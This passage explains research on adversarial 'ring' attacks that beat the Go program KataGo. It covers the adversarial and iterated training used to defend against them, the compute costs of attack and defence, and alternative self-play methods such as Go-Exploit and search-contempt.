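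Early in 2023, Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's forum thread about Pelrine's wins that KataGo's latest network had improved a lot, but mostly in positions close to the final capture. He said the learning would take more networks to "propagate backward" to earlier positions. Until then, he expected that players could still exploit KataGo by making the loss of the ring inevitable long before the capture.

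He gave more detail in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum. His example was a ring with a fairly large eye, and he compared two successive networks, about 21 and 22 networks after the new training began. The search took about 5,000 visits to find the key attacking move with the older network and about 500 with the newer one. Both networks rated the move as good once the search had given it a few visits, and nearly all the visits in each search came before it first tried the move.

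In this position, training had corrected the value head first, and the key move's low prior was the remaining obstacle. Wu explained that the network had to learn the later steps of the attack before the key move. It had to keep filling the ring's liberties, play back inside the eye after losing three stones there, and evaluate the ring as capturable throughout. Otherwise, the search would have gained nothing from trying the key move.

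Wu's account may also explain why very large searches had failed before. He wrote that if an older network underrates several moves in a row, even ten million visits might not be enough. This agrees with the earlier calculation for refutations with two surprising moves.

By the same calculation, the wait for a move's first visit is proportional to 1/P², where P is the move's prior, so even a small change in the prior matters. Another participant in the thread reported that the prior of a correct move in one cyclic position had risen from 2% to 7.8% over three successive networks, which would shorten the wait by a factor of about 15.

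### What the added positions achieved

Training on blind-spot positions worked against the original attack. Wang and colleagues tested a network from May 2023, after five months of this training. The original adversary, which had won every game against the 2022 network playing without search, won none of 50 games against the new network with 32 visits per move. Even without search, the new network won 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page of the project's website. Most of the improvement is therefore in the network itself.

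Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the newer networks, and it began to win again. It still captured rings, but now built them around the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Tseng and colleagues later did the same with KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which they estimated had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training on rings as the May 2023 network.

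The table shows each network's results against the adversary trained to beat it. The last column converts the two win rates into Elo points and divides the difference by the number of doublings between the two visit counts.

| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search | KataGo's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no added rings | 97.3% | 72% at 10,000,000 | about 40 Elo |
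| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | about 55 Elo |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | about 70 Elo |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | about 35 Elo |

The adversary played only 40 games against the May 2023 network at 100,000 visits and won seven, so its true win rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 33%.

The adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits rises from one trained network to the next, but this doesn't mean that the added positions made KataGo worse, because the adversaries differ and the later ones had more training in total than the one of May 2023. At 65,536 visits, the adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of games against the December 2023 network, while the adversary trained against the December network won 27%. The December network therefore had a weakness that its own adversary hadn't found.

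In February 2024, Wu added positions from the December adversary and the gift attack to KataGo's training. By May, the December adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. KataGo learned to resist the December adversary faster than it had learned to resist the original one. So KataGo can learn to defend against a particular attack within a few months, but this protects it much less against the next one.

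KataGo could defend against all the cyclic attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate in the same way, by capturing the adversary's stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. Those stones have few liberties and cannot escape, so an amateur who knows this defence can use it successfully almost every time. KataGo has trained on many positions in which this defence decides the game, but its networks seem to learn how to handle particular shapes rather than the general rule.

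The training seems to have at least narrowed the range of attacks that work. The December adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, while the original adversary had varied it. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack against KataGo at 512 visits. According to *Positional adversarial training*, he succeeded by making a threat that had another obvious purpose, capturing a tail of stones attached to the ring. KataGo seemed to detect that connecting the tail would be a disaster, but then missed its last chance to save the ring.

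The May 2024 adversary's attack was much easier to copy. It simply builds a larger, longer ring. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network with this attack on his third attempt, although KataGo had 4,096 visits per move.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The added positions came from a few known attacks, so KataGo might have needed more varied ones. Tseng and colleagues tested this with iterated adversarial training, which alternates between training the victim against an adversary and the adversary against the improved victim. They started with KataGo's June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and completed nine rounds.

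In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, which gave rings a far larger share of training than the few tenths of a percent in KataGo's. The rest were ordinary self-play, which preserved its general strength. The victim had 300 visits per move and the adversary had 600. When the victim's win rate stopped rising, Tseng and colleagues froze it and trained the adversary to beat it, usually starting with very low victim visits and raising them as the adversary improved. The victim's training data also kept the games from all earlier rounds, which made it less likely to lose its defense against an old attack.

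With 256 visits, every victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. The victims seldom won every game, even though the adversaries still played Go badly. With only four visits, the victims kept losing many games.

All nine adversaries attacked rings, but they set up the rings in different ways. The first got the victim to make a ring with an eye, and the second put a very large group inside the ring. Later ones used small inner groups, then inner groups with one to three kos. The ninth used four stones in a diamond, almost the smallest inner group possible. The victims had to learn many of these variations separately, although Tseng and colleagues say the differences hardly matter to a human defender.

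The last victim beat all eight adversaries from the earlier rounds. The ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of its games against that victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. The last victim and the KataGo network shared a weakness even though they had learned from different cyclic positions.

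Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had no access to the eight earlier victims. The first, described earlier, leaves many of its stones open to capture. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The second passes on its first few turns, for unclear reasons, and then builds a fairly conventional ring. Its win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range.

The experiment may understate what more rounds could achieve. Training an adversary against a victim that searches takes a lot of compute, so in rounds five to eight the adversaries trained against victims using at most 64 search visits, and at most 16 in two of those rounds. The last few victims therefore trained against adversaries that a modest search could already beat. Stronger adversaries might have improved them more.

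The defence also made KataGo slightly weaker. At 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the last victim, a difference of a little over 100 Elo points. The victim was still far above human level, but this loss of strength may help explain why KataGo's developers gave cyclic positions such a small share of the training.

### Search after training

Extra search helps a trained network a lot against some attacks and little against others. From 512 to 4,096 visits, the last victim gained roughly 270 to 300 Elo points per doubling of visits against the two adversaries with no access to earlier victims. That is more than the nearly 200 points KataGo gained per doubling in ordinary play. Against the ninth adversary, the same victim gained only about 30 points per doubling between 4,096 and 65,536 visits.

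Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by this rate of improvement. An agent has inference-compute robustness if more search quickly improves its results against an adversary. For comparison, they played each network against a copy of itself with 512 visits and measured how fast its results improved as it searched more. When the victim used the same number of visits, the strongest adversaries won more games against it than the copy did. KataGo therefore needs more search to beat these adversaries, which play Go badly, than to beat itself at 512 visits.

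Training on rings hasn't clearly made search better at repairing the remaining error. Each doubling of search helped the May 2024 network against its own adversary about as little as it had helped the June 2022 network. But the 2024 network started from a higher level. It lost 56% of its games with 65,536 visits, while the 2022 network had lost 72% with ten million, about 150 times as much search.

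This comparison probably overstates how much training on blind-spot positions helped, because the two adversaries were trained differently. The original adversary trained against victims using up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary that attacked the May 2024 network trained against victims using at most 1,024, and it was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped its training to save computation. With longer training, it might have won more games against victims using many visits.

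It's also hard to tell in advance whether an attack will survive more search. The two attacks that collapsed at 4,096 visits had trained against victims with at most 512, but so had the ninth adversary, which still won 42% of its games at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an adversary may be less likely to learn a trick that works only against shallow search if its training starts from one that already beats a searching victim. But this doesn't explain all their results, since one of the two attacks that collapsed had started from the original adversary.

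A plateau in the adversary's training also doesn't prove that the victim is safe. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it found rings that worked against search. One of the later adversaries stopped improving at a win rate of 4%, but the ninth adversary had a much better attack on the same victim.

### What attack and defence cost

Who has the advantage depends on what the comparison includes. One approach is to divide the adversary's entire training by the victim's entire training. By this measure, all the attacks on trained networks were fairly cheap:

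| Victim | Adversary's training as a share of the victim's | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits |
| Last of the nine victims | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits |
| Last of the nine victims, attacked without earlier victims | 5% | 81% at 512 visits |

But most of the victim's computation went into learning Go, which it would have had to do anyway. Defending against a known attack takes much less additional computation. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used the equivalent of 282 days on one V100 graphics card to train the victims and 5,114 days to train the adversaries, so finding the attacks took about 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

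This helps a defender who receives the attacks from someone else, as KataGo's developers did. Other defenders must find the attacks themselves as well as train against them, and they have to find every kind that works, while an attacker needs only one.

Wang and colleagues hoped that more training on rings would eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much compute. In their test, retraining the adversary against the May 2023 network took another 1,155 V100 days, and each percentage point of win rate took more compute than it had against the untrained network. The later attacks don't continue this trend. The December 2023 adversary needed 1,098 additional V100 days and the May 2024 adversary only 293, although both started from the May 2023 adversary. Tseng and colleagues attribute the shorter training partly to a shorter series of training opponents and partly to luck, so it doesn't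 show that KataGo had become easier to attack. But there's no sign yet that the compute needed is becoming prohibitive.

Nine rounds of defence didn't increase the compute needed for an attack at low visits either. The adversary that leaves its stones open to capture won more than 60% of its games at 256 visits after about 500 V100 days of training. The original adversary had needed more training than that to reach the same level against the undefended network. But the defence held against this attack at 4,096 visits, so its main benefit may be to force attackers to find one of the less common attacks that still work against a longer search.

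### Changing where self-play games begin

All these defences depend on someone noticing the blind spot first. Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, changes self-play so that it reaches a wider range of positions by itself. The agent keeps an archive of positions and starts many of its training games from one chosen at random. It also varies its moves at random for the first few turns after that position, so the exploration reaches the middle and end of the game. KataGo's added positions work similarly, except that people choose them.

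Trudeau and Bowling tried two kinds of archive: one of positions from earlier training games, and one of positions from the search tree, including many that the agent never played. The second kind could matter for blind spots, since the value head's estimates in the search tree influence every move.

After the same amount of training, the four versions of Go-Exploit won 64 to 67% of their games against standard AlphaZero in 9-by-9 Go and 59 to 64% in Connect Four. Their value heads also predicted results more accurately. In Go, their average squared error was 0.214 to 0.241 on positions from the agent's own games, compared with 0.293 for AlphaZero, and 0.165 to 0.179 on positions from the search tree, compared with 0.244.

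Part of the gain comes from starting games halfway through, because they finish sooner and the agent gets more results from the same amount of play. In 9-by-9 Go, Go-Exploit completed about twice as many games per training step as AlphaZero did. In a related technique, KataGo occasionally branches off from a game by playing a different move. Trudeau and Bowling added KataGo's ways of varying games to AlphaZero in Connect Four and found that these methods helped less than Go-Exploit did.

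It is uncertain whether Go-Exploit would have found KataGo's problem with rings. Its archive contains only positions that the agent's own games or searches reach, and these seldom include a large ring under attack. Even if one appeared, both players would continue from it with the same networks, and it might be that neither would attempt the capture. The improvement in prediction doesn't settle this, because Trudeau and Bowling compared the value head with the results of the agent's own games. A value head can predict those results well and still be wrong about the position, as in the example with 98 wins out of 100.

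### A search that looks for the opponent's mistakes

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes the search so that self-play favours positions the opponent is likely to misjudge. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent finds better replies as the number of visits grows. In search-contempt, the agent's own moves follow the usual rule, but once a position with the opponent to move reaches a set number of visits, the search freezes each move's share of those visits and picks later replies at random in those proportions.

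Suppose the limit is five visits, and the opponent's move X has received three and move Y two. From then on, the search follows X about 60% of the time, even if further search shows that X loses. The agent therefore gives a high value to moves that tempt the opponent into X. This resembles the search that Wang and colleagues gave their adversary, which also models the victim as repeating its mistakes.

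Joshi first tested the method in queen-odds chess, where the stronger side starts without its queen and needs the opponent to make mistakes. The table shows how often Leela won against a fixed opponent with each kind of search:

| Positions searched per move | Standard search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The standard search did worse with 20,000 positions than with 800. According to Joshi, a longer search assumes the weaker opponent will find replies that it would actually miss, so Leela stops setting traps. This can happen even if Leela's evaluations are right, because the error is in its assumption about the opponent. That makes it a different problem from KataGo's trouble with rings.

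Joshi proposes training on ordinary chess games in which both sides use search-contempt. With 1,000 visits per move and a limit of five, wins and draws were about equally common, which he considers suitable for learning. He estimates from a quick look through the games that interesting positions were 20 to 30 times as common as with the standard search. He suggests that networks trained on such games might be harder to attack.

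Whether search-contempt helps remove a blind spot depends on whether a longer search corrects the error. Search-contempt steers towards positions where a few visits and a long search lead to different evaluations. Errors that a 1,000-visit search can correct should therefore appear more often in training, and the networks could learn from them. But if KataGo rates a doomed ring of stones as safe after five visits and still does so after 1,000, the two evaluations agree, and search-contempt does not steer towards that position. Many of the worst cyclic positions are like this, since KataGo needed far more than 1,000 visits to solve them or did not solve them at all.

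An adversary with its own network doesn't have this limitation, because it learns from games it wins and can learn to evaluate a ring correctly while the victim still gets it wrong. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest training against a varied population of agents instead of a single copy. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while under attack. In all the attacks described here, each version of the victim stayed frozen while the adversary practised against it, so it could lose thousands of games to the same mistake.
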